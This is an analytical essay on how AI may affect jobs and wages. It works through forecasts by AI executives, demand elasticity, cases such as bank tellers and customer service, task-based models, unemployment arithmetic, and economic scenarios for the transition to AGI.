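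Amodei's commercial interest is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether his forecast is too pessimistic or too optimistic. A frightening forecast advertises a powerful product, while a reassuring one may help a company that wants to sell shares or avoid regulation. Rogelberg points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when their chief executives softened their tone. People with similar interests also disagree. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, expects no effect on the number of jobs, while Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has said AI will be able to automate most white-collar work within 18 months. Amodei says his warnings are meant to give governments and companies time to prepare.

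Judging by past forecasts, Altman's own distinction is useful. People who run AI companies may be good at predicting the technology and still be wrong about jobs, which also depend on customers, managers and laws. Even if Suleyman's forecast of what AI can do turns out to be correct, it would not show how many people employers will need.

Amodei's forecast is hard to score mainly because he said "could" without giving a probability. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

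| Probability a reader takes "could" to mean | Score if unemployment reaches 10% | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Amodei's words could describe a 10% chance or an 80% chance that unemployment reaches 10%. If it never does, the first forecast would have been very good and the second bad, so we can't judge precisely how well he forecast. Readers can still write down their own probability and score that.

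The first six months of the window have passed without a rise in unemployment. That alone should change a reader's mind only slightly. Suppose someone gave the forecast a 50% chance and thought unemployment was equally likely to reach 10% in any of the 48 months of the window. With about 42 months left, the probability should now be:

0.5 × (42 / 48) / (0.5 × (42 / 48) + 0.5) ≈ 47%

The fall should be somewhat larger in practice, because unemployment usually climbs for a year or more before it reaches 10%, and it went down over the past year.

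The forecast could also fail because people acted on it. Amodei has said risks to employment may limit how fast companies deploy AI in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*. If governments slowed deployment to protect jobs, low unemployment in 2030 would be weaker evidence of what AI could have done. Without such a slowdown, the end of 2028 is a good time to check. If unemployment is still below 6% then, it would have to rise by more than four points in the remaining 17 months to reach 10%, about as fast as it did in the financial crisis of 2008–09.

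## When cheaper work means fewer jobs in an occupation

If AI makes workers ten times as productive, as Amodei suggested in May 2026, they can all keep their jobs only if customers buy ten times as much. The effect of faster work on jobs in an occupation therefore depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall, and also on which tasks remain for people.

### How a lower price can add or remove jobs

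The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI lets each translator at an agency produce 25% more pages. Translators' pay is the agency's only cost, and competition forces it to pass the whole saving on to clients. Each page takes 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 times as much work as before, so the price falls by 20%. Clients buy more pages, but each page needs less work. The combined effect is:

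employment = 1.25^(elasticity − 1) times its old level

Suppose instead that translators' pay is only half the cost of a page, and the rest goes on offices, sales and software. The same 25% gain then lowers the cost to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9 of its original level, a fall of only 10%. Clients respond to a 10% price cut, although each page needs 20% less work.

| Elasticity | Change in jobs if labour is the only cost | Change in jobs if labour is half the cost |
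|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11% | −16% |
| 1 | None | −11% |
| 1.5 | +12% | −6% |
| 2.1 | +28% | None |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) models labour as the only cost, so the threshold between losing and gaining jobs is an elasticity of demand of 1. When labour is half the cost, the threshold rises to about 2.1. An elasticity above 1 is therefore not enough to show that an occupation will grow.

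The example leaves out the cost of the AI. If AI adds 5% of the old cost to each page, the 12% gain in the first column shrinks to 2%. It also assumes that clients get the saving. If the agency keeps it all as profit, the price stays the same and the agency needs 20% fewer translators, whatever the elasticity. Better translations could attract clients without any price cut. But clients might instead use AI themselves, which would reduce demand for translators at every price.

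### Why cloth and steel first added jobs and then lost them

The elasticity of demand can change as a product gets cheaper. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed far more workers. Later productivity gains reduced employment. US makers of woven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000 in the same period. Imports explain some of the later losses, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

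His explanation is that people value different uses of a product differently. People will pay a high price for their first set of clothes, but will buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, each price cut makes many new uses affordable. Once people have all the clothes and curtains they want, further price cuts increase sales only a little.

A hypothetical market shows how this makes employment rise and then fall. A hundred customers each want one unit of a service, and the maximum prices they will pay are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Labour is the only cost, at $20 an hour.

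| Price | Customers who buy | Hours of work per unit | Total hours of work | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20 | 4 | 80 | 4 |
| $50 | 50 | 2.5 | 125 | 1 |
| $20 | 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.25 |
| $10 | 90 | 0.5 | 45 | 0.11 |

Workers become more productive at every step. The first step increases hours of work by 56%, and the later steps more than reverse that increase.

Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. He calls these estimates very rough. He also assumes a particular spread in how much buyers value each product, which guarantees that elasticity is high at high prices and low at low ones. The close fit to the historical data supports his account but isn't an independent test of it.

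AI's effect on jobs in an occupation depends partly on how much demand high prices are now holding back. Many people with a legal problem never pay a lawyer, so cheaper legal advice might attract many new customers. But a company would still run its payroll only once a month if doing so became cheaper. Where demand is elastic, faster progress in AI would add jobs faster, so we can't predict from the speed of progress alone whether an occupation will gain or lose jobs. Each market also moves down the table as prices fall, so a service that gains jobs in the first years of AI may lose them later.

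Demand also stops protecting workers once a machine can do the whole job, though this has rarely happened. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But this count is a poor measure of job losses, because an occupation can stay on the list after losing most of its workers, as textile work did.

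### What happened to bank tellers

People who think AI will create jobs often cite bank tellers. Cash machines became widespread in the United States in the 1980s. They cut the number of tellers at an average urban branch from about 21 to 13, according to remarks by Bessen quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more. To employ as many tellers as before, banks needed about 62% more branches (21 / 13 ≈ 1.62).

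*Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. But Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes the number as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. If both are right, most of the growth came before cash machines were common, so the machines can't have caused it. They may be only part of the reason for the later stability, since deregulation also led banks to open branches.

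The work changed too. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time building relationships with customers and selling them financial products, as Bessen describes.

Mobile banking then reduced the need to visit a branch. Schickling reports that the share of customers who mainly banked at a branch fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. There were 339,200 tellers in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects a further 13% fall by 2035. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30%. The decline would be 43% if measured from the Ford School's figure of 600,000.

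Even this decline comes mostly from reduced hiring. The Bureau's projection implies that about 31,300 tellers will leave the occupation each year and that banks will replace about 26,800 of them.

Schickling, who works for an investment firm, thinks AI is still in its "ATM phase", automating tasks while leaving the structure of work intact. That fits the employment data so far. But teller employment was stable for about thirty years before it fell, and those stable years gave no sign of the decline. The same AI model could power a system that helps a tax adviser fill in forms, which is like a cash machine, and one that lets people file their own taxes without an adviser, which is like mobile banking.

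### Two occupations that already use AI

The number of US customer service representatives fell 4.8% in the year to May 2025. By comparison, if every representative had achieved the 15% gain in output per hour that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, and the number of customer issues had stayed the same, employers would have needed 13% fewer representatives.

The actual fall is what we would expect if AI had reached a little over a third of representatives and demand hadn't changed. It is also what we might see if AI had reached most of them and customers had asked for more help, or if companies had moved call centres abroad. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many customer contacts companies handled and how many of those went to human representatives in the United States.

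Optimists often cite radiologists, who interpret medical scans. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas points to more than 870 radiology AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and argues that they help radiologists without replacing them. The number of tools shows that the technology is available, but not how many radiologists hospitals would have employed without AI, or whether cheaper readings led doctors to order more scans.

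### Why automating some tasks can make the others more valuable

Customer demand determines how much work there is, but the value of each worker also depends on how the tasks in a job fit together. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which one bad step spoils the whole result, as when the failure of a single seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the paper's model, the value of the work is the quality of each task multiplied together. When AI takes over a task, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better.

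Suppose a consultant has three hours to analyse data, prepare slides and advise the client. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and an hour gives a quality of 1. AI can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.8, slightly worse than the consultant would in an hour.

no AI: 1 × 1 × 1 = 1

AI does the analysis: 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.8

AI does the analysis and slides: 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.92

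AI does everything: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

The work is worth most when the consultant concentrates on the client, even though AI does the other two tasks less well. Without the consultant, the value falls by almost three quarters.

A firm would pay the consultant at most the difference between the last two results. The table shows how this maximum changes as AI improves, ignoring the cost of the AI.

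| AI's quality on each task | Value with the consultant advising the client | Value with AI alone | What the consultant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.92 | 0.51 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 0 |

Better AI at first makes the consultant more valuable, because good advice is now paired with much better analysis and slides. The consultant's contribution peaks when AI's quality is 2, then falls to zero when AI can advise the client as well as the consultant can with all three hours. Autor (2026) explains in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that from then on, a person's work is worth only the computing it saves. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that workers in such jobs shouldn't become complacent while their value is rising.

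These gains are large partly because, in this example, three hours on a task make it three times as good as one hour would. Extra time often helps less than that. If quality rises only with the square root of the time spent, automating the analysis raises the value from 1 to 1.2 instead of 1.8, and automating the slides as well lowers it to 1.11. Higher value per worker also doesn't guarantee more jobs. If each consultant can serve twice as many clients, a consultancy needs twice as many clients to keep the same number of consultants busy.

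The model also implies that firms may adopt AI for several tasks at once, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating others. Evidence from software firms is consistent with this, since coding tools did little to increase finished output while people still had to review the code.

Imas adds that employers have the strongest reason to automate the last task. A firm may hesitate to spend $10 million automating one task if its workers would still have 19 others to do, but if that task is the only one left, the firm can save the whole wage bill. Jobs with few tasks reach that point sooner, so Imas worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about consultants, who score much higher on exposure to AI.

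### Whether AI removes the easy or the hard tasks

The O-ring model treats all tasks as equally difficult. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) examine jobs in which some tasks need much more training than others. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so pay should rise and employment should fall. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so pay should fall and employment should rise.

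Accounting clerks and inventory clerks illustrate the difference. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations from 1980 to 2018. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the work of solving problems. Inventory clerks lost some of the most skilled parts of their job, such as computing prices, but still counted and stocked goods. Hourly pay in the table is adjusted for inflation.

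| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They rated how much expertise a task requires by how rare and specialised the words in its description are, on the theory that experts develop precise terms that other people seldom use. Occupations whose required expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade had about 5% lower employment growth, after adjusting for the number of tasks. A rise of a full standard deviation went with about 18% higher pay.

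The number of tasks in an occupation matters separately. A 10% increase was associated with about 14% more employment and 3% higher pay. AI can therefore reduce employment in an occupation by removing many of its tasks, even if they are the hard ones.

This is better evidence for a general tendency than for a forecast about one occupation. Changes in expertise alone account for only about 2% of the differences in employment growth between occupations. Autor and Thompson also assume that demand is elastic, and they concede that accounting clerks may have lost jobs because firms needed only so much accounting. Their taxi driver example is also ambiguous. The number of drivers grew to about three and a half times its 1980 level by 2018, while their pay grew more slowly than other workers'. Navigation apps made knowing the streets less important, but ride-hailing apps also made taxis easier to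 order, which probably attracted new passengers.

*The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022), a study of job adverts, supports only half of the expertise theory. It found that after automating, employers asked for more detailed skills and offered 8.7% higher pay. These increases occurred in both routine and non-routine jobs, whereas the theory predicts lower pay wherever machines take over the hard tasks. Adverts show what employers offer new staff, but not how many people they employ.

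### When employers redraw the job

All these calculations assume that tasks stay divided among jobs in the same way, but employers can change that division. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a radiologist who reads scans and advises other doctors, while a technical specialist checks quality. If AI reads the scans, the hospital could create one broad role that combines advising doctors with supervising the AI, or it could have a senior doctor advise and a specialist monitor the AI. Combining the roles rewards people who can do both, while separating them rewards people who are very good at one.

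*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) develops a theory of when a machine is likely to split a job and when it is likely to widen one. A machine tends to split a job if it fits in through standard interfaces, so that one worker can give it material and another can use the result without knowing the background. It tends to widen a job if running the machine requires the worker's own knowledge of the case. Alternatively, a senior worker may take over the machine, and the junior role disappears. For example, if senior lawyers had AI draft the contracts that junior colleagues used to draft, the firm would keep the same number of senior lawyers but stop hiring beginners.

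Counting jobs by title can mislead when work moves from one title to another. If a hospital moves image checking from radiologists to "AI governance specialists", statistics will show a loss in one occupation and a gain in another, even if the same people do the work.

### From an exposure score to a forecast

Exposure scores contain almost none of this information. In a widely cited 2023 estimate that Imas discusses, Eloundou and colleagues found that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of US workers. They counted a task as directly exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. Gans and Goldfarb argue that scores that simply add up tasks overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other. The same scores can understate displacement in narrow jobs such as truck driving.

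Gans lists six questions to ask after seeing a score. They cover the exposed tasks, the remaining expertise, the use of freed time, job boundaries, demand and gaps in the data. The list below adapts them to produce a numerical forecast for 2030, using US customer service representatives as the example. There were about 2.6 million of them in May 2025.

1. How much human work will AI save? Assume that agents take over contacts that now fill 25% of representatives' time, and that AI suggestions make people 15% faster at the rest. Each contact then needs 0.75 / 1.15 ≈ 0.65 times as much human work on average. The 15% comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and the 25% is a guess.
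2. How far will the cost fall? Assume that labour is 70% of the cost of a contact and that AI adds 5%. The new cost is 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 + 0.05 ≈ 0.81, a fall of 19%.
3. How much more support will companies provide? Customers with working products don't call just because support is cheap, so the elasticity is probably below 1. But companies that now keep callers waiting might answer more of them.
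4. Which tasks will remain? Agents that take the simple contacts leave people with harder ones, which should raise pay and narrow the range of people who qualify. Suggested replies do the opposite by giving beginners the answers that experts know. Pay could therefore move either way.
5. Can the freed time improve the service? A representative with more time might solve a problem fully and prevent a second call. That would please customers but reduce the number of contacts.
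6. Will employers redraw the job? If they pass difficult complaints to technicians or sales staff, the official count of representatives will fall by more than the amount of work people do.
7. How many employers will have made the change by the deadline? Assume those responsible for half of the work.

The first three answers and the last one give the change in jobs, compared with what employment would have been without AI:

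| Elasticity | Change at employers that adopt | Change across the occupation | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −30% | −15% | −400,000 |
| 1 | −19% | −10% | −250,000 |
| 2 | None | None | None |

With an elasticity between 0.3 and 1, the forecast is a loss of 10% to 15% of jobs. If AI agents take over 50% of workers' time instead of 25%, the loss at an elasticity of 0.3 rises from 15% to 25%. Companies that use AI agents already know how many contacts the agents resolve without help, and publishing those figures would improve this forecast more than a better exposure score would.

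## When displaced workers cannot find other work

If AI removed 400,000 customer service jobs, many of the people who held them would move to other occupations, some of which might be growing because AI had made other things cheaper. Mass unemployment would follow only if those other jobs didn't appear or displaced workers couldn't get them.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes three ways technology changes the demand for workers. Displacement lowers demand, because machines take over tasks that people did. Higher productivity raises it, because lower costs leave customers with more to spend, partly on work that people still do. New tasks also raise it. For example, computers took over some office work but created jobs in programming and database design.

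Acemoglu and Restrepo measure the demand for workers by the total amount that employers pay them:

total pay = output × labour share

Automation raises output and lowers labour's share of it. Total pay falls if the drop in that share more than offsets the rise in output.

Suppose a country produces 100 and its workers receive 60. AI takes over tasks that earned workers 6, and the country keeps spending the same share of its income on those tasks. Labour's share of output falls from 60% to 54%, so output has to rise by 11% (60 / 54) to restore total pay. The table applies the simplest version of the model, before firms add other equipment or create new tasks.

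| Cost saving on the automated tasks | Change in output | Change in total pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.6% | −9% |
| 50% | +4% | −6% |
| 80% | +10% | −1% |
| 90% | +15% | +3% |

So-so automation, which costs only slightly less than the people it replaces, harms workers most. In this example, AI has to cut the cost of the tasks by about 83% before total pay recovers. If new tasks replace half of the lost work, a cut of a little under 60% is enough.

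The saving also depends on how expensive workers are. Ageing made factory workers scarce in Germany, Japan and South Korea, and Acemoglu and Restrepo think this may explain why automation seems to have been better for workers there than in the United States.

They estimated the three effects for US private industry. The figures are percentages per year, and total pay is per person in the population.

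| | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Growth in total pay | +2.5 | +1.33 |

In the four decades before 1987, new tasks made up for almost all the work lost to automation, but after that they made up for only half. Still, most of the slowdown in pay growth came from productivity growth, which fell by almost 0.9 percentage points, while the balance between displacement and new tasks worsened by about 0.3 points.

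Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement from falls in an industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital couldn't explain. They didn't observe tasks directly, so if employers gained bargaining power and held down pay, this method would count the resulting fall in labour share as automation.

Displaced workers also need other industries to hire them. Between 1850 and 1870, as reapers and harvesters spread, the labour share in US farming (the share of the industry's income that goes to workers) fell from 33% to 17%. Although farming was a third of the economy, total demand for workers rose because spending moved to manufacturing, which used much more labour. Today's growing service industries have about the same labour share as manufacturing, so a shift in spending from manufacturing to services no longer raises demand for workers much.

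### Lower pay, a lower labour share and unemployment

A fall in total pay can leave everyone employed. Suppose 100 people earn $1,000 a week each, and the total that employers will pay them falls by 10%. If wages can fall, all 100 may keep working for $900 a week. If wages can't fall, ten people lose their jobs and the other 90 still earn $1,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model leaves out this split between lower wages and lost jobs.

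A fall in labour's share of income is a separate matter from displaced workers being unable to find other work, because workers can earn as much in total as before from a smaller share of a larger economy.

In most models of advanced AI, wages fall until everyone has work, so the models can predict very low pay but never unemployment. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) calls this a gap in the research, because people who lose a job often spend time unemployed, lack the skills for the available jobs, and face wages that don't adjust.

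One cause of unemployment is pay that can't fall. If AI can do a job for $8 an hour and the minimum wage is $15, an employer has no reason to hire a person for it. Contracts and employers' reluctance to cut pay also keep wages from falling. In the US payroll data, any adjustment to AI so far seems to have come through hiring rather than pay.

Retraining also takes time. A hospital may have vacancies for nurses, but an insurance clerk can't fill one next month.

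When displaced workers spend less, businesses that have nothing to do with AI may cut jobs too. Suppose AI moves $100 billion a year from workers, who would have spent $90 billion of it, to shareholders, who spend $40 billion. Unless new borrowing or investment makes up the $50 billion difference, businesses such as shops and restaurants lose that much in sales. A central bank can encourage borrowing by cutting interest rates, and companies are now investing heavily in data centres. The risk of wider job losses would be greater if the data centre boom ended while AI was still displacing workers.

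### How fast displacement would have to be

US employers hired 5.4 million people in October 2026, and 5.2 million people left or lost a job, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026) puts the hires at 3.4% of all jobs, which implies about 158 million jobs. Most people who leave a job do so by choice. In July, 3.1 million quit and 1.7 million were laid off or dismissed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). *Job Market* (Carter, 2026) puts October layoffs at 1.57 million.

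These figures give a rough idea of how long people take to find work. About 6.8 million people are unemployed. If they had all been laid off, and 1.57 million more joined them each month while the same number found jobs, the average person would be unemployed for a little over four months:

6.8 / 1.57 ≈ 4.3

AI's effect on unemployment then depends on how many people it displaces and how long they search:

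extra unemployed = people displaced per year × years each takes to find work

If AI displaces 2 million people a year and each takes six months to find a job, about 1 million people are unemployed because of AI at any time. The table reverses this calculation. It uses the US labour force of 170.5 million, and its percentages are shares of the 164 million people who have jobs.

| Time to find other work | Displacement that adds one point to unemployment | Displacement that raises it from 4% to 10% |
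|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | 4.8 million a year (2.9%) | 28 million a year (17%) |
| 1 year | 1.7 million a year (1.0%) | 10.2 million a year (6%) |
| 2 years | 0.9 million a year (0.5%) | 5.1 million a year (3%) |

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The displacement comes on top of normal turnover and continues for years. With an average search of one year, unemployment gets only about two thirds of the way to its new level in the first year.
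- Everyone keeps looking. If some people gave up, the official rate would rise by less.
- Layoffs are the only way into unemployment. In fact some people quit or are looking for a first job, and some laid-off workers find a new job at once, so 4.3 months is only approximate.
- The search takes no longer when more people are searching.

The last assumption is the weakest. If employers hired no more unemployed people than they do now, each displaced worker would add one to the number of unemployed. Displacing 1% of workers a year would then raise the unemployment rate by about one percentage point each year.

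Unemployment would rise noticeably once AI displaced somewhere between 1% and 3% of workers a year. A lower rate would be enough if people needed two years to find work. US executives expect AI to cut employment at their own firms by about 0.4% a year. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, cognitive occupations lose about 22 million jobs by 2030. Spread over four years, that is 5.5 million jobs a year, or 3.4% of workers. These losses would add 13.5 million people to unemployment only if the average job search lasted about two and a half years, or less time if most of the losses came near the end.

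Layoffs would be a poor early warning of displacement. About 3.3% of workers leave their jobs each month, so an employer with average turnover could shrink by almost 10% in three months just by not hiring. October's hiring figures gave little sign of it either. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services, which are vulnerable to AI, led the rise in vacancies, while hiring and layoff rates held steady. Firms can advertise jobs they never fill, but industries that were rapidly replacing people with AI would have little reason to advertise more jobs.

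### When automation outruns capital

How long people search for work depends partly on how much of it AI has left for them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies what happens as that work runs out. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.) In its model, tasks are ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The economy needs some of every task, so more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

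Automation then pushes wages both up and down. Machines increase the output of the automated tasks, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But the same number of people now share fewer tasks, which makes each person's work less scarce. The result depends on how much capital, such as computers, robots and factories, the economy has for the automated tasks.

For a given amount of labour, and with the same ease of substitution between tasks that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas become:

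output = 1 / (a² / K + (1 − a)²)

wage = output² × (1 − a)²

Here *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do, and *K* is capital relative to labour. People earn a wage of 1 when machines do nothing. In the model, wages cannot fall below 1, because at that wage people can compete with machines at the automated tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage if K = 10 | Labour share if K = 10 | Wage if K = 20 |
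|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 91% | 3.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 65% | 6.9 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 38% | 7.7 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 11% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 9% | 1.1 |

If automation rises from 70% to 80%, the wage falls by a fifth if capital stays at 10, but rises by about two thirds if capital doubles. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Rising wages are weak reassurance, because the table shows that with capital at 10, wages more than quadruple before they collapse, and the labour share is already falling while they rise.

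Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. They chose the 20-year and 5-year timelines for AGI to match the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
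| Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about three years |
| Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some hard ones always remain | They collapse early and begin to recover around year nine |

The last scenario matters most to people who doubt that AI will ever do everything. Wages can collapse for years even if some work always needs a person, because the economy hasn't yet built enough capital to make workers scarce again.

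Where hard tasks always remain, wages collapse for good only if the share of tasks left to people shrinks faster than capital can grow. In Korinek and Suh's settings, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run, far faster than it has grown in large economies. If capital could grow by only 5% a year, wages would collapse once that share shrank by more than 5% a year.

Land and minerals can make the outcome worse, since nobody can produce more of them. In a version where 10% of income goes to such resources, wages peak after about ten years even at the slow pace of the first scenario. Societies could protect wages by reserving some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people.

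Everyone has a job in all these simulations, so a collapse means very low pay. In a country with a minimum wage, the same collapse would put people out of work.

### If computing can do all work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers, with robots where necessary, can eventually do every kind of work, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, which can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows.

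AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If only people did it, their limited number would restrict what a growing supply of computing could produce. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it isn't worth the computing it would use.

A person's wage then approaches the value of the computing needed to replace them. Suppose replacing an hour of an electrician's work takes computing that could otherwise produce $40 worth of goods. The electrician keeps earning $40 an hour however rich the economy becomes. Supplementary work that firms leave to people pays less than the value of the computing needed to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate it.

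The labour share tends to zero because computing grows and the number of people doesn't:

labour share ≤ human work / (computing + human work)

Both quantities are measured in units of computing. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. Even at the lower figure for a brain, 8 billion brains do about 80,000 times as much computing as all the computers. The computers' total capacity would have to double about 16 times before the limit on the labour share fell to half. But AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same work. If it needs a thousandth as much, about six doublings would be enough.

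Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off than they were before AI. Otherwise, a group of them could move to a zone without AI, work as people used to, and produce more than they were earning outside. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result because the two use different starting points. In the table of wages above, pay can fall from 4.7 to 1.0, but never below 1.0, its level with no automation. Restrepo's argument rules out only a fall below 1.0, so people who start out in an economy that has already automated a lot can still lose pay.

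### Smooth and sudden transitions

How workers reach this future depends on what limits automation. If the software exists but computing is scarce, the transition is smooth. Firms use their limited computing where it is most valuable, and people leave each automated task gradually. Wages in an occupation may fall for a while, but total wages keep rising.

If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for software that works, the transition is sudden. Suppose no program can settle insurance claims reliably, and then one can. Every insurer adopts it at once, and employment in that task drops immediately. Claims handlers who can do other tasks switch to those. When AI can do the last of those tasks, their pay falls in one step to the cost of the computing that replaces them. Meanwhile, workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn unusually high pay.

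Restrepo assumes full employment in both cases. In practice a sudden transition is more likely to cause unemployment, because it displaces many people with the same skills at the same time.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, raise several objections:

- Some work is valuable because a person does it. Spectators want to watch human athletes, for example. Restrepo replies in his slides that even if everyone prized such work, it would bring rising wages to only a select few.
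- Materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth however much computing there is. People's wants also change as they get richer, towards healthcare and education for example, and some people want to work for its own sake.
- Workers may not gain from a move to full automation that starts from today's partly automated economy. Pay has tended to fall when machines took over an occupation's most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.
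- Computing may not keep growing fast. The yearly improvement in how much computer chips can do per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–13.

The objection about computing affects when the outcome would arrive more than what it would be. Thompson and colleagues themselves note that better algorithms can make up for slower chips. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. The objection about today's workers is more serious, because most people care about how their pay compares with what they earn now.

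### Why hard tasks could keep human work valuable

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the strongest case that people will stay valuable. They apply the bottleneck argument to the whole economy. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP, and nothing else changed. With their preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.3, output would be:

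(1 / (1 − 1/3))^(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.19 times its old level

Output rises by only about 19% (they give 18%), because people still have to do the other two thirds. As the automated part becomes almost free, nearly all customer spending goes to the part that needs people. In their model, the labour share eventually rises to 100% if some tasks always need a person, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten class, but falls to zero if AI can do every task.

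Today's data can't show which of these outcomes is coming. When Jones and Tonetti simulate AI as a continuation of past automation, growth follows almost the same path for about 75 years whether or not some tasks always need people. When they assume machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks still need a person. This result shows how strongly output depends on the last few tasks that need people, though infinite output isn't a realistic forecast. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks.

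Workers could lose this protection if AI and robots learn the remaining tasks. They could also lose it if customers accept substitutes for those tasks, for example by choosing an automated hotel over a staffed one. If the elasticity were 0.75 instead of 0.3, automating the same third of GDP would multiply output by 3.4, and human tasks would limit output much less.

The remaining tasks may also suit only a few people. Jones and Tonetti assume workers are interchangeable, so in their model anyone can move to the work that is left. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars can earn ever higher pay while most people's work loses value.

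Finally, automation may advance faster than capital accumulates. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a method they call heroic. By their estimate, people did 67% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 19% in 2023, a fall of about 1.7% a year. In the slower version of Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital, wages would collapse if AI automated the remaining work at 5% a year, about three times the rate since 1950.

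### A checklist for mass displacement

| Condition | How to observe it |
|---|---|
| AI takes over most of the work that displaced people could move to | Hiring falls in the occupations that former office workers usually enter, as well as in the ones they leave |
| Lower costs and new tasks create too little work to replace what AI takes | Total pay per person, adjusted for inflation, falls while output rises |
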